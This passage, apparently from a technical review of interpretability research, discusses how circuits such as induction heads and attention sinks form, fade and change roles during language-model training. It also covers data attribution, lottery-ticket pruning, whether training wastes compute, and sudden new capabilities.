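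5. *Ablate the circuit at each checkpoint.* Record the effect on the margin, the direct effect where it applies, and the weight norm. If they diverge, look for components that compensate.
6. *Ablate random components of equal size.* Draw at least 100 sets, preferably from the same layers as the circuit, and report their spread. A network may become more or less sensitive to *any* damage as it trains, and this comparison shows whether the circuit is special.
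7. *Repeat the training with different random seeds.* The same circuit may use different heads in each run, so match heads by what they do and not by their position. Twenty checkpoints from one run show how that network developed, but they count as a single run when estimating how often a circuit forms or fades.

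## How circuits form and change in language models

Researchers found most of the mechanisms described so far in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Language models learn thousands of skills at once from ordinary text, and researchers usually have only one training run of each large model to study. But some developers publish checkpoints from these runs, so others can track how circuits change over trillions of tokens of training.

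In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in the Pythia models and found that individual components changed during training while the algorithm stayed similar. One attention head can stop doing a job while another takes it over. Gradient descent may therefore preserve a useful computation without preserving the heads that first performed it. Newer studies have looked at how many heads change roles and what happens to them after they do.

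### Induction heads that change roles

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked attention heads across eight to ten training checkpoints in each of three models. Two of the models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, use all their weights on every token. The third, OLMoE, is a *mixture of experts* that uses only about one billion of its roughly seven billion weights on each token. The test sequences were random tokens that contained a pair AB and, later, a second A. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to B more than 50 times as much as to a baseline position.

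At least three heads passed this test within about the first 2% of training in each model: by 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, whose first public checkpoint is at 20 billion. The number of induction heads then stayed level or fell slightly, but the first and final circuits overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of about 0.3.

This low overlap has different causes in different models. In OLMo, the overlap is low because the circuit kept its original head but grew from one head to three. In Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads lost the induction pattern. OLMoE's two strongest early heads attended to the right token more than 150 times as much as the baseline at first, but no more than 3 times as much by the end.

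To find out whether such heads had stopped contributing, Xu ablated them and measured the change in accuracy on the copying test, in percentage points:

| Heads | Main target of attention at the end | Effect of ablation when the circuit formed | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, former induction heads | First token | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia, final induction heads | Token to copy | Not reported | −3.8 |
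| OLMoE, one former induction head | First token | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, another former induction head | Earlier copy of the current token | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, a head that never did induction | Earlier copy of the current token | Not reported | −3.2 |

Heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever the text, are called *attention sinks*. The former induction heads that became sinks no longer mattered for copying, which is consistent with training having pruned them. The OLMoE head that came to attend to earlier copies of the current token still mattered for copying. Xu argues that it moved to a different step of the same computation, because finding the earlier occurrence of a token is part of copying what followed it. Someone who measured only the head's attention score for induction would wrongly conclude that training had pruned it.

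The early and late effects are hard to compare because the finished models got only 4–5% of the test sequences right, so ablating a head could lower their accuracy by only about 5 points at most. When the circuit formed, ablation lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 points. Comparing heads at the same checkpoint is safer. In that comparison, ablating the sinks did no more damage than ablating random heads from the same layers, while ablating the other heads in the table did clearly more. Only OLMoE had heads that changed steps in this way, and each model comes from a single training run.

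### When attention sinks appear

Induction heads appeared and disappeared during training, but the number of sinks only grew, from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Sinks made up at least half of all heads by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE, more than ten times as many tokens as the induction heads took to form. Pythia's first sinks and its induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint, so it is unclear which formed first.

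In OLMo, the share of sinks rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints, but these were 147 billion tokens apart, so the change could have been gradual. The share rose more steadily in the other two models. The first sinks appeared in the middle of the network. Layers near the bottom acquired them much later or not at all, and none of the three models ever had a sink in its first two layers.

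Xu identified sinks on sequences of random tokens, so a head identified as a sink may still respond to ordinary text.

Some heads changed well before they began to copy. Xu measured roughly how many independent directions a head's output varied in. For Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens of training. The head's attention to the right place was still less than four times the baseline at 1.1 billion tokens, but reached 172 times the baseline by 6.3 billion. All ten final induction heads that Xu examined showed a similar early rise. Heads with other roles did too, so the rise indicates that a head is specialising but not which role it will take on.

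### Features that fade after accuracy levels off

Bayazit and colleagues used their crosscoders to follow individual features instead of whole heads. They studied subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "the keys are" to "the keys is". Pythia-1B's accuracy was near chance at 128 million training tokens, rose above 90% by 4 billion, and then hardly changed.

The features behind this accuracy kept changing. The table gives each feature's estimated effect at three checkpoints as a share of the total across the three:

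| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

By the end, the "-ans" feature had a little over a quarter of the effect it had at 1 billion tokens. Features for broader grammatical classes, which had barely mattered at first, had become more important. The "woman" feature lost most of its influence and then regained some, so a feature that has faded at one checkpoint can recover later. Bayazit and colleagues found few features that mattered at both the first and last of these checkpoints but not in between, and most of those were hard to interpret.

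They saw a related trend in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Early in training, features were often specific to one language. For number agreement, the most important features overlapped more between languages after 341 billion training tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. The overlap was greatest among languages in Latin script. Hindi shared mostly simple features with the others, such as punctuation detectors.

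This resembles Pope's prediction that narrow circuits merge into general ones, but new multilingual features may instead have formed separately and displaced the old ones. The crosscoders cannot distinguish between these explanations. The evidence for the trend from word pieces to grammar relies on people's descriptions of the features, and features from very early checkpoints are generally harder to describe.

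### Does a task keep using the same components?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a model relies on the same components for different examples of a task. They examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about four trillion tokens. The six tasks included addition, multiple-choice questions and *indirect object identification* (the Mary and John task).

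For each example, they used integrated gradients to score the model's 272 components (its attention heads and blocks of ordinary neurons). The top 10%, or 27 components, formed that example's circuit. Components that appeared in at least 95% of these circuits formed the task's circuit. *Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, which means about 12 to 18 of the 27 components recurred in nearly every example. Reuse fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, it was 19–26% (five to seven components) on the Mary and John task and at most 19% on the others.

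If training steadily strengthened one circuit for each task, reuse might be expected to rise. High reuse early on does not show that the model already had a working circuit, because its accuracy on addition and most of the multiple-choice questions stayed near chance for most of the main stage. The recurring components may have done general work that any prompt requires.

Falling reuse could mean that a model has developed more specialised components for different examples. Results from five finished models make this plausible. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29 points. But typically only about 4% of an example's neurons belonged to the task's circuit, even when a neuron had to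 recur in just half of the examples to be included.

### Why falling necessity need not mean pruning

Li and Subramani also measured how much accuracy depends on the shared components:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random components} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

The random components come from outside the circuit and match it in number and type.

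When each example's circuit included the top 30% of components, the Mary and John circuit had a necessity of 50–70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage. The study also included checkpoints from two *anneals*, short final stages in which the learning rate falls and the model trains on selected data, here about 51 billion tokens. After these anneals, the circuit's necessity fell to 9–13%.

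The drop could mean that the circuit became less important, or that the rest of the model became more fragile. These invented accuracies show the difference:

| Situation | Intact model | Without random components | Without the circuit | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the anneal | 100% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| After it, if the circuit matters less | 100% | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| After it, if the model is more fragile | 100% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

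In the last row, removing the circuit does as much damage as before, but removing random components now does almost as much. OLMo-2-1B is sensitive to random ablation. On a multiple-choice task about colours, removing random components after the anneals cut accuracy from 93–98% to 38–63%, while removing the circuit cut it to 28–30%.

Necessity can also fall because examples share fewer components. Reuse on the Mary and John task dropped to 7% after the anneals, or about two of the 27 components in the smaller circuits. Each example might still depend on a strong circuit, but the necessity score covers only the components that nearly all examples share. Backup components could also lower the score.

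The study searches for circuits separately before and after the anneals, so the two sets of scores can describe different components. To test for pruning, researchers would need to ablate the circuit found before the anneals at the later checkpoints and report the damage from random ablation separately.

The anneals added little more than 1% to the tokens the model had seen, yet accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on addition and from 38% to 98% on the colour task. Reuse on the colour task also rose, to 30–33%. Li and Subramani think the selected data probably emphasised material related to the tests. If so, the circuits changed because training on that data rewarded different behaviour. But the learning rate changed at the same time, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

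### Removing and repeating training text

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the data directly by changing which samples a model learned from. Their method, *mechanistic data attribution*, first estimates how much each training sample $z$ strengthens a chosen head:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

$f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the correct token on random repeated sequences, and $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the sample $z$. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's weights only. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss and adjusts for the weights moving more easily in some directions than in others. Without $H$, the formula is the earlier product of two examples' gradients, with $f$ replacing the second example's loss. A positive value means training on the sample should strengthen the head.

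The researchers then retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights, keeping the original settings and data order. They focused on the period when an induction head formed, which for the smallest model was steps 1,000 to 1,999, or about a million samples. In one set of runs, they blocked the gradients from the roughly 10% of samples with the highest estimated influence. In another, they inserted extra copies of high-influence samples, which were also about 10% of the samples examined, or about 12% in the largest model.

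Removing the samples delayed or suppressed the head's formation, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or inserting random samples had little effect. Previous-token heads showed the same pattern. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between checkpoints, because the experiments changed the training data and compared the chosen samples with random ones.

The heads nevertheless reached similar final scores, which the growth law for a two-weight pathway may explain. If the gradient is half as large throughout, the pathway takes twice as long to reach half its final strength, at $t \approx 4.6$ instead of 2.3, but its final strength is the same. A language model is far more complicated, but the influence scores are reasonably consistent with this explanation. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, so the remaining 90% still helped strengthen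 the head.

The interventions covered at most the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps. They show that certain samples affect how quickly the head forms, but not what would happen if a model were never trained on such samples.

### Why repetitive markup helps

Many of the most influential samples were long, repetitive passages of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics) or XML (a format that labels data with tags). One XML file listed colour settings and repeated nearly the same string of random-looking characters for each colour. Ordinary word statistics do little to predict such a string. But after one copy has appeared, an induction head can predict much of the next, token by token, so a single sample provides many gradients that strengthen the same circuit. Even seemingly meaningless text, such as a few letters repeated over and over, had high influence.

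Repetition did not explain the whole effect. Chen and colleagues built a comparison set with the same repeated two- and three-token sequences and controlled for the type of text. This set strengthened the head less than the samples their method had chosen.

They also asked a language model to extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-weight model, then wrote programs that generated new text from these patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores at the end of the formation period by 10–16% in all four models. In the largest model, patterns from the smallest model worked better than patterns from its own top samples, which suggests that similar text drives the circuit's formation at each of these sizes.

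### Training on 5% of the samples

Influential samples appeared at a steady rate throughout the formation period. The researchers replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400–1,500 with sets of samples from steps 1,000–1,100, 1,300–1,400 and 1,900–2,000. All three sets strengthened the head more than random replacements did. The rapid rise in the head's score therefore did not depend on a particular batch appearing at a particular time.

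In another run, they randomly blocked the gradients from 95% of the samples during the formation period, and the head's score still rose substantially. Pythia uses 1,024 samples per step, so only about 51 contributed to each update. If the samples are independent, averaging over 51 instead of 1,024 makes the gradient about 4.5 times noisier but doesn't change its expected direction. The result fits the earlier argument that a circuit grows when many examples push its weights the same way.

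The run shows that induction heads don't depend on a few irreplaceable samples, but not that they can form without repetitive text. A random 5% of the data still contains about 5% of the influential samples, or roughly 5,000 of the top 100,000. A stricter test would remove all highly repetitive text, including the weaker examples, throughout training.

### Effects beyond one head

Repeating influential samples also improved the models' use of context, and removing them made it worse. Chen and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the average loss on the first 50. The result supports the link between induction heads and in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues had proposed. But the same samples could have trained other circuits that use context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden causes of this kind.

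In the largest model, the response also spread across heads, with one head's induction score falling by 0.26 while others rose. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can redistribute a circuit's work among spare heads, but they call this observation preliminary.

The researchers retrained only models with 160 million weights or fewer. For OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion weights, they only ranked the training samples. The top samples included tables, lists of similar phrases and code-like patterns, which repeated a structure more often than an exact string. It is still unknown whether removing these samples would delay the formation of an induction head in models of that size.

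## What the view implies about wasted compute

Even if training leaves many pathways weak or unused, it wastes compute only if an available procedure reaches the same result with less. A procedure is available if engineers can follow it without knowing in advance how the run will turn out. The compute it uses includes any search, scoring or trial runs it requires.

Four features of training might be wasteful in this sense:

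- weights that end up unimportant
- updates that cancel because examples push the weights in opposite directions
- circuits that the network learns and later drops
- time spent on plateaus

### What a training run costs

When a language model processes a token, most of its weights take part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out the gradients takes about twice as much again. This gives the usual estimate of training compute:

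$$C \approx 6\,N D$$

A model with $N = 1.485$ billion weights that trains on $D = 100$ billion tokens needs about $8.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

Suppose engineers then delete 80% of the weights. The model may take less compute to run, but all the weights were involved in every training step, so the deletion saves none of the $8.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. To save training compute, the engineers have to delete weights earlier. If they do so after a fraction $f$ of the training, the run costs $f + 0.2(1-f)$ of the original amount:

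| When 80% of the weights go | Training cost |
|---|---|
| At the end | 100% |
| Halfway through | 60% |
| After 10% of training | 28% |
| After 5% of training | 24% |
| Before training | 20% |

These savings are upper limits, reachable only if the engineers know which weights to keep, the smaller network learns just as well, and the hardware can skip the missing weights.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether a small subnetwork could have learned the task alone. They used this procedure:

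1. Give a network random starting weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a share of the weights, starting with the smallest.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again.

In "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis," Frankle and Carbin trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values, usually repeating these three steps many times. They called the remaining subnetwork a *winning ticket* if, when trained alone, it matched the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. On small image tasks, they found winning tickets with 10–20% of the original weights or fewer.

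In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. The ticket's starting weights mattered as well as its connections. With the same connections but new random starting weights, training took 2.5 times as long as with the original ones, and accuracy was half a percentage point lower.

Finding such a ticket takes far more compute than it saves on a single run. If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, seven rounds leave 21%. Even on hardware that skips deleted weights perfectly, those rounds use the compute of 3.95 ordinary training runs, and the ticket still has to be trained. Each use of the ticket then saves 79% of a run, so it takes five uses to save as much compute as the search used. Frankle and Carbin report that their method can require 15 or more consecutive trainings,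 which is why they did not try it on larger datasets.

The original method also failed on some larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The subnetwork's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points below the full network's and little better than a random subnetwork's. It matched the full network when they used *rewinding*, which resets the weights to their values from early in training instead of the start. ResNet-50's weights were reset to their values from 5.5% of the way through training. For Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, 3.5% was enough.

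Rewinding shows that a subnetwork able to finish training without the rest of the network exists early in training. But the researchers chose its connections by training the full network to the end, so the experiment does not show that anyone could have identified the subnetwork 5.5% of the way through training.

Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, found that a more stable training method allowed large networks to be reset all the way to their starting weights. Their experiments suggested that tickets retrain to the same regions of weight space that the earlier training had found. They concluded that iterative magnitude pruning could not have found existing tickets without first training the dense network. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a variant that keeps the trained weights and resets only the learning-rate schedule, so it still needs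 the full training first.

### Finding the ticket early

*Drawing early-bird tickets* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed a search that takes less compute. As *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) explains, engineers train the full network for a few passes through the data and, after each pass, list the parts they would delete. When the list hardly changes from one pass to the next, they delete those parts and train only the rest.

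According to *OrthoReg* (2020), the list of what to prune can settle after about 10% of the usual training. If pruning at that point halves the compute needed for each later step, the whole run uses 55% of the original compute. *Winning Lottery Tickets in Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports a similar saving for networks that generate images, where early-bird tickets cut training time by 47%, or by 53.5% when combined with lower-precision arithmetic. In the same comparison, two methods that prune even earlier saved no time and produced worse images.

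This is fairly direct evidence of waste in those image networks, since the procedure needs no knowledge of the final result. Some larger claims need more care. Rice University's *Early Bird uses 10 times less energy to train deep neural networks* (2020), a press release, reports 10.7 times less energy. If the full network trains for 10% of the usual time before pruning, pruning alone can't cut energy use by more than a factor of 10, even if training the ticket then takes no energy. A larger saving requires finding the ticket earlier or making another change, such as using lower-precision arithmetic.

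A stable list can also be wrong if it leaves out pathways that start growing late. According to *OrthoReg*, removing 75% of a network this early inevitably removes important connections. *Early-Bird Diffusion* has since applied the method to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

### Are losing pathways the price of a search?

The main counterargument is that nobody knows at the start which pathways will become useful. Training many of them may be the way to find out that uses the least compute, even if most end up contributing little. Frankle and Carbin similarly conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a subnetwork with good starting weights, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks. They said they had not tested this.

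Extra pathways could help by raising the chance that at least one starts well. Suppose each pathway has a 1% chance of starting well enough to learn the task. A network with 50 independent pathways contains at least one good one 39% of the time, and a network with 500 does so 99% of the time. The larger network may finish training with hundreds of idle pathways, but deleting 450 at random before training would usually make it fail. Real pathways share weights and errors, so they are not independent, but a pathway's usefulness after training is still a poor guide to its usefulness at the start.

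If this argument is right, random deletion should do more harm than informed deletion. Frankle and colleagues found that the difference depends on how oversized the network is. On CIFAR-10, random subnetworks of VGG-16, which has 14.7 million weights, could match the full network's accuracy as long as they kept about 17% of its weights. Most of VGG-16's weights were unnecessary for this task, even as candidates in a search for a good subnetwork. Random subnetworks of ResNet-20, which has only 274,000 weights, had to keep at least 80%. Below those sizes, accuracy depended on which weights were kept.

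The argument is also weaker once the winners become predictable. To find when the outcome is settled, Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained network and trained the two copies on differently ordered data. They then mixed the finished networks' weights in varying proportions. If the error stays low at every mixture, the copies have reached the same connected region of solutions. This happened for ResNet-20 when the copies were made at least 3% of the way through training, but for ResNet-50 only from about 20%. Much of the search for a region therefore ends early, although the test does not identify which weights will matter within it.

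The final size of Pinson's merged neurons was also predictable early, from their starting angles, when the weights began very small. But a study of a language model gives evidence against relying on early leaders. *What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ranked the attention heads of a model with 1.485 billion weights by their role in copying. None of the leading heads at 0.3 billion tokens was in the top eight at the end of training, so keeping only the early leaders would have deleted all eight of the final ones. That checkpoint came after only 0.3% of the run, so the result does not rule out a good prediction at 5% or 10%.

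### Why zeros don't always save time

Even a perfect prediction saves little compute if the hardware can't use it. Chips for neural networks multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and a zero in a block usually takes as long to process as any other number. Frankle and Carbin deleted individual weights, which leaves zeros scattered through the network, and noted that the result did not suit existing hardware. Early-bird methods can avoid this problem by removing whole filters (groups of weights that each detect one pattern in an image), leaving an ordinary but smaller network.

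In OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), researchers forced most of the weights in language models to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. They wanted to make circuits easier to understand, not to save compute.

One resulting circuit predicts whether a Python string should end with a single or double quotation mark. It uses two neurons and one attention head to detect the opening mark and copy its type. The circuit still works when the researchers delete the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections.

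At a fixed model size, forcing more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models could be both more capable and easier to interpret. OpenAI describes training sparse models as inefficient and says dense models are "fundamentally more efficient to deploy". So the small size of the quotation-mark circuit does not mean the rest of the model was wasted, because other tasks need other connections, and removing them before training makes the model less capable.

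### Updates that cancel

The second possible source of waste is opposition between examples. Mircea and colleagues measured how much of each change in loss cancels when some tokens improve and others get worse. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$, their measure of cancellation is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

Suppose the loss falls by a total of 75 units on some tokens and rises by 25 on the others. The net improvement is 50 out of 100 units of change, so $D = 0.5$. If the loss instead falls by 52.5 and rises by 47.5, the total change is still 100 units, but the net improvement is only 5, a tenth as much, and $D = 0.95$.

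Mircea and colleagues observed these two values before and after language models' loss began to fall more slowly. The average size of the changes also shrank, from 0.75 to 0.5, but this accounts for a further slowdown of only 1.5 times, so cancellation was the main reason for the slowdown. The researchers also found that the loss surface became flatter during this period, which counts against the explanation that training steps had become too large for it.

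Cancellation between gradients indicates wasted compute only if another procedure could separate the conflicting examples and learn from both with less total compute. Cancellation alone therefore doesn't show that 95% of the compute was wasted. For example, a model that predicts fair coin flips and already gives each side a probability of 0.5 can't improve, but its gradients still cancel completely because every head pushes the prediction one way and every tail pushes it back. More generally, gradients must cancel on average at any minimum of the loss.

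A larger network can do some of this separating, because it has more weights on which two examples need not conflict. Mircea and colleagues fitted the loss after the slowdown with

$$L_T \approx L_d \left(\frac{t_d}{T}\right)^{r_d}$$

The slowdown begins at step $t_d$, when the loss is $L_d$. $T$ is a later step, and $r_d$ sets how fast the loss keeps falling. For a model with 14 million weights, $r_d$ was 0.013, so doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by 0.9%. For OLMo-7B, which has about seven billion weights, $r_d$ was 0.053, so doubling the steps lowers the loss by 3.6%.

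Each training step takes more compute in a larger model, but a smaller model may not be able to reach the same loss. A model with 472 million weights finished at a loss of 2.80. To match that, the 14-million-weight model would need roughly a trillion times as many steps as it took to reach its slowdown, if the fitted curve held that far. The curve can't be trusted over that range, but it shows that the smaller model would not get the same result with less compute.

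Mircea and colleagues suggest that directly reducing the opposition between gradients could improve models without making them larger, but they don't test a method for doing so. The Nexus optimiser made gradients more similar, which improved downstream results but not the pretraining loss. Whether that saves compute depends on the goal and on how much extra computation the optimiser needs.

### Dropped circuits and plateaus

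A circuit that disappears may still have helped to build its successor. The first stage of the modular addition curriculum was not wasted, although little of its exact solution survived. The counting circuit that networks learned for the easier task had to change for the harder one, but networks trained on the harder task from scratch failed.

Other temporary circuits seem unnecessary, but leaving them out may not save compute. When researchers prevented in-context learning from forming in the character-labelling task, the later strategy still developed almost as usual, and the network needed about as much training.

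Grokking is a clearer case of waste. Prieto and colleagues avoided the long period of memorisation by removing the part of the gradient that only increased the model's confidence, and they could do this without knowing the final circuit.

A plateau is wasteful if a different starting point or optimiser would shorten it and still give the same result. Raising the starting weights from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the time to reach half strength from 49.7 to 12.2 under the growth law for a pathway of four equal weights, without extra compute. In a real network, larger starting weights can also lead to lazy training and worse generalisation, so the result may differ. The updates made while one circuit is on its plateau may also be training many others, so that time is not necessarily wasted.

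### Choosing early data to build a circuit

If a circuit forms slowly because few examples train it, engineers can try to supply those examples sooner. Chen, Cheng and colleagues did this for the copying circuit. They divided the copying into *binding* (recording which token came before), *matching* (finding the right earlier place) and *transport* (copying the answer forward).

The researchers first trained a separate model with 350 million weights and used Mechanistic Data Attribution to rank texts by how much each would help binding and matching. They then started the main model's training with 1.2 billion tokens of selected text. The first 40% of this text scored highly for both steps, and the rest scored highly for matching. Ordinary training then continued up to 100 billion tokens. They trained a comparison model on the same texts, but spread the selected ones through the run.

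The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better:

| Training tokens | Ordinary order | Selected text first |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 12.618 | 12.562 |
| 82 billion | 12.604 | 12.550 |
| 100 billion | 12.558 | 12.503 |

The model with selected text first passed the ordinary model's final result at 82 billion tokens, which suggests it needs 18% fewer tokens. But the final difference in perplexity is only 0.4%, which corresponds to 18 billion tokens because both curves are nearly flat by then. Each full-length result also comes from a single run. Three pairs of shorter runs, with different starting weights, all favoured the selected text, by 1.0–1.6% at 3 billion tokens. The early benefit therefore seems reliable, but the size of the benefit at 100 billion tokens is less certain.

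Several controls support the idea that timing matters. Examples chosen with a checkpoint from the period when matching was forming worked better than examples chosen with the finished 350-million-weight model. At 3 billion tokens, a special phase of 1.2 billion gave the lowest perplexity, 25.68, compared with 25.85 for 0.3 billion, 25.78 for 2 billion and 25.92 for no special phase. These results fit the growth law, in which extra examples help a circuit most while it is growing and do little once it has removed its share of the error.

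For a single run of this size, a net saving in compute is doubtful because the method itself uses compute. To choose the length of the special phase, the researchers ran the main model five times for 3 billion tokens each, or 15 billion tokens in total, nearly as many as the 18 billion saved. Training the 350-million-weight model adds less than 1% to the compute of the main run, but ranking texts could take much more. If the smaller model had to compute a gradient once for the whole pool of about 125 billion candidate tokens, that would take about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, more than the $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ saved. Ranking only a sample would take less compute, and engineers could reuse the ranking and the chosen schedule for other models.

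Faster copying also helps only with tasks that copying can do. In a smaller model with 160 million weights, putting the binding examples before the matching ones slightly improved perplexity on mathematics and code, but not on web text. The researchers then asked that model about 435 facts from web pages. When trained in the ordinary order, it chose the right token 45% of the time with the passage available, but only 19% with the relevant part masked. The model could often use a fact in the passage without having stored it, and a better copying circuit does not supply the missing knowledge.

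### Training on formal derivations first

Engineers can also start with artificial data that requires useful operations from the first training step. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a model with 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations. Each example gave some premises, the steps so far and a conclusion to reach, and the model had to produce the next step. For instance, it had to derive "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Randomly renaming the symbols made it harder for the model to rely on particular letters.

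The researchers then discarded the weights tied to the logical symbols, kept the rest, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared it with a model that started from random weights and with models first trained on nested brackets or simple algorithms such as sorting.

| First stage | Final perplexity | Final accuracy on 17 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
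| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Algorithms | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Formal derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

According to Cheng and colleagues, the derivation model reached 80% accuracy on these tasks 36 billion text tokens sooner than the model with no first stage. That is a large saving for 2.5 billion tokens of derivations, which a program can generate with little compute. However, the model with no first stage finished at 77.3%, so it apparently reached 80% and then fell back. When accuracy fluctuates around the threshold, the number of tokens saved depends heavily on which threshold is chosen.

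The choice of tasks also favours the first stage. The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first stage reached 80%, so a task that only the ordinary model had learned would have been excluded. On overall perplexity, derivations were no better than brackets, and the improvement over no first stage was just under 1%. The evidence for a saving is therefore stronger for certain skills than for language modelling as a whole.

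The derivation model was also easier to prune. With about 33% of its weights removed, it matched the accuracy of the unpruned ordinary model, partly because it started ten points ahead. But at 40% sparsity, its accuracy fell by 14.4% relative to its own starting level, compared with an average of 26.8% for the models trained first on brackets or algorithms.

The derivation model had learned more than the others from the same amount of text, using only 2.5% more tokens than the ordinary model. However, it would look more wasteful than the others by a simple count of removable weights.

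## What the view implies about sudden new capabilities

When a plateau ends, a network can gain a new capability within a small part of its training. Researchers call such a capability *emergent*. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) use the same word for a capability that is present in larger models but not in smaller ones.

Researchers study emergence during training by comparing checkpoints of one model, and emergence with size by comparing finished models, which often differ in their data and training time as well. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The largest model is 13 times the size of the next largest, so we can't tell from these numbers whether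 accuracy jumped at a particular size or rose steadily in between.

Circuits explain changes during training more directly than they explain differences between small and large models. But they could also make a capability depend on size, because a small model may have too few weights for a circuit, or may learn it too slowly to finish before training ends.

### Five steps that all have to work

Suppose a task takes five steps, and the network succeeds only if it gets all five right. If the steps are equally reliable and fail independently, the chance of success is the reliability of one step to the fifth power:

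| Reliability of each step | Success on the whole task | Success gained if one step improves by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.06 points |
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.41 points |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.81 points |

The last column matters if training scores only the final answer. Improving one step then helps 13 times more when the other four are each 95% reliable than when they are each 50% reliable, so the gradient for each step grows as the others improve. The network therefore actually learns slowly at first and then fast, for the same reason that a pathway of several weights has a slow start and a rapid middle.

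Training text may instead spell out every step, so that each step has its own loss and can improve steadily, independently of the others. Success on the whole task still climbs from 3% to 77% as accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 95%, although learning inside the network has not sped up. A sudden rise in a score can therefore come from a change in how the network learns or from how the task is scored, and an accuracy curve alone doesn't show which.

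### The induction-head transition

Olsson and colleagues studied a case in which learning itself sped up. They measured in-context learning in 34 transformers as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically assigns the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

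Induction heads formed during the same period of training. One-layer models, which cannot form them, never gained much in-context learning. The measure is an average loss, so a pass/fail threshold could not have produced the sudden improvement. The researchers also found no change in the learning rate or weight decay at that point.

The transition left a visible bump in the overall training loss. It also changed individual predictions in the way an induction head should. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

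This timing is only a correlation, so Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design. They let each head blend each token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion the head learned, which made induction heads possible within a single layer. If induction heads cause the transition, one-layer models with blended keys should go through it too, and deeper models might go through it earlier, and both of these happened.

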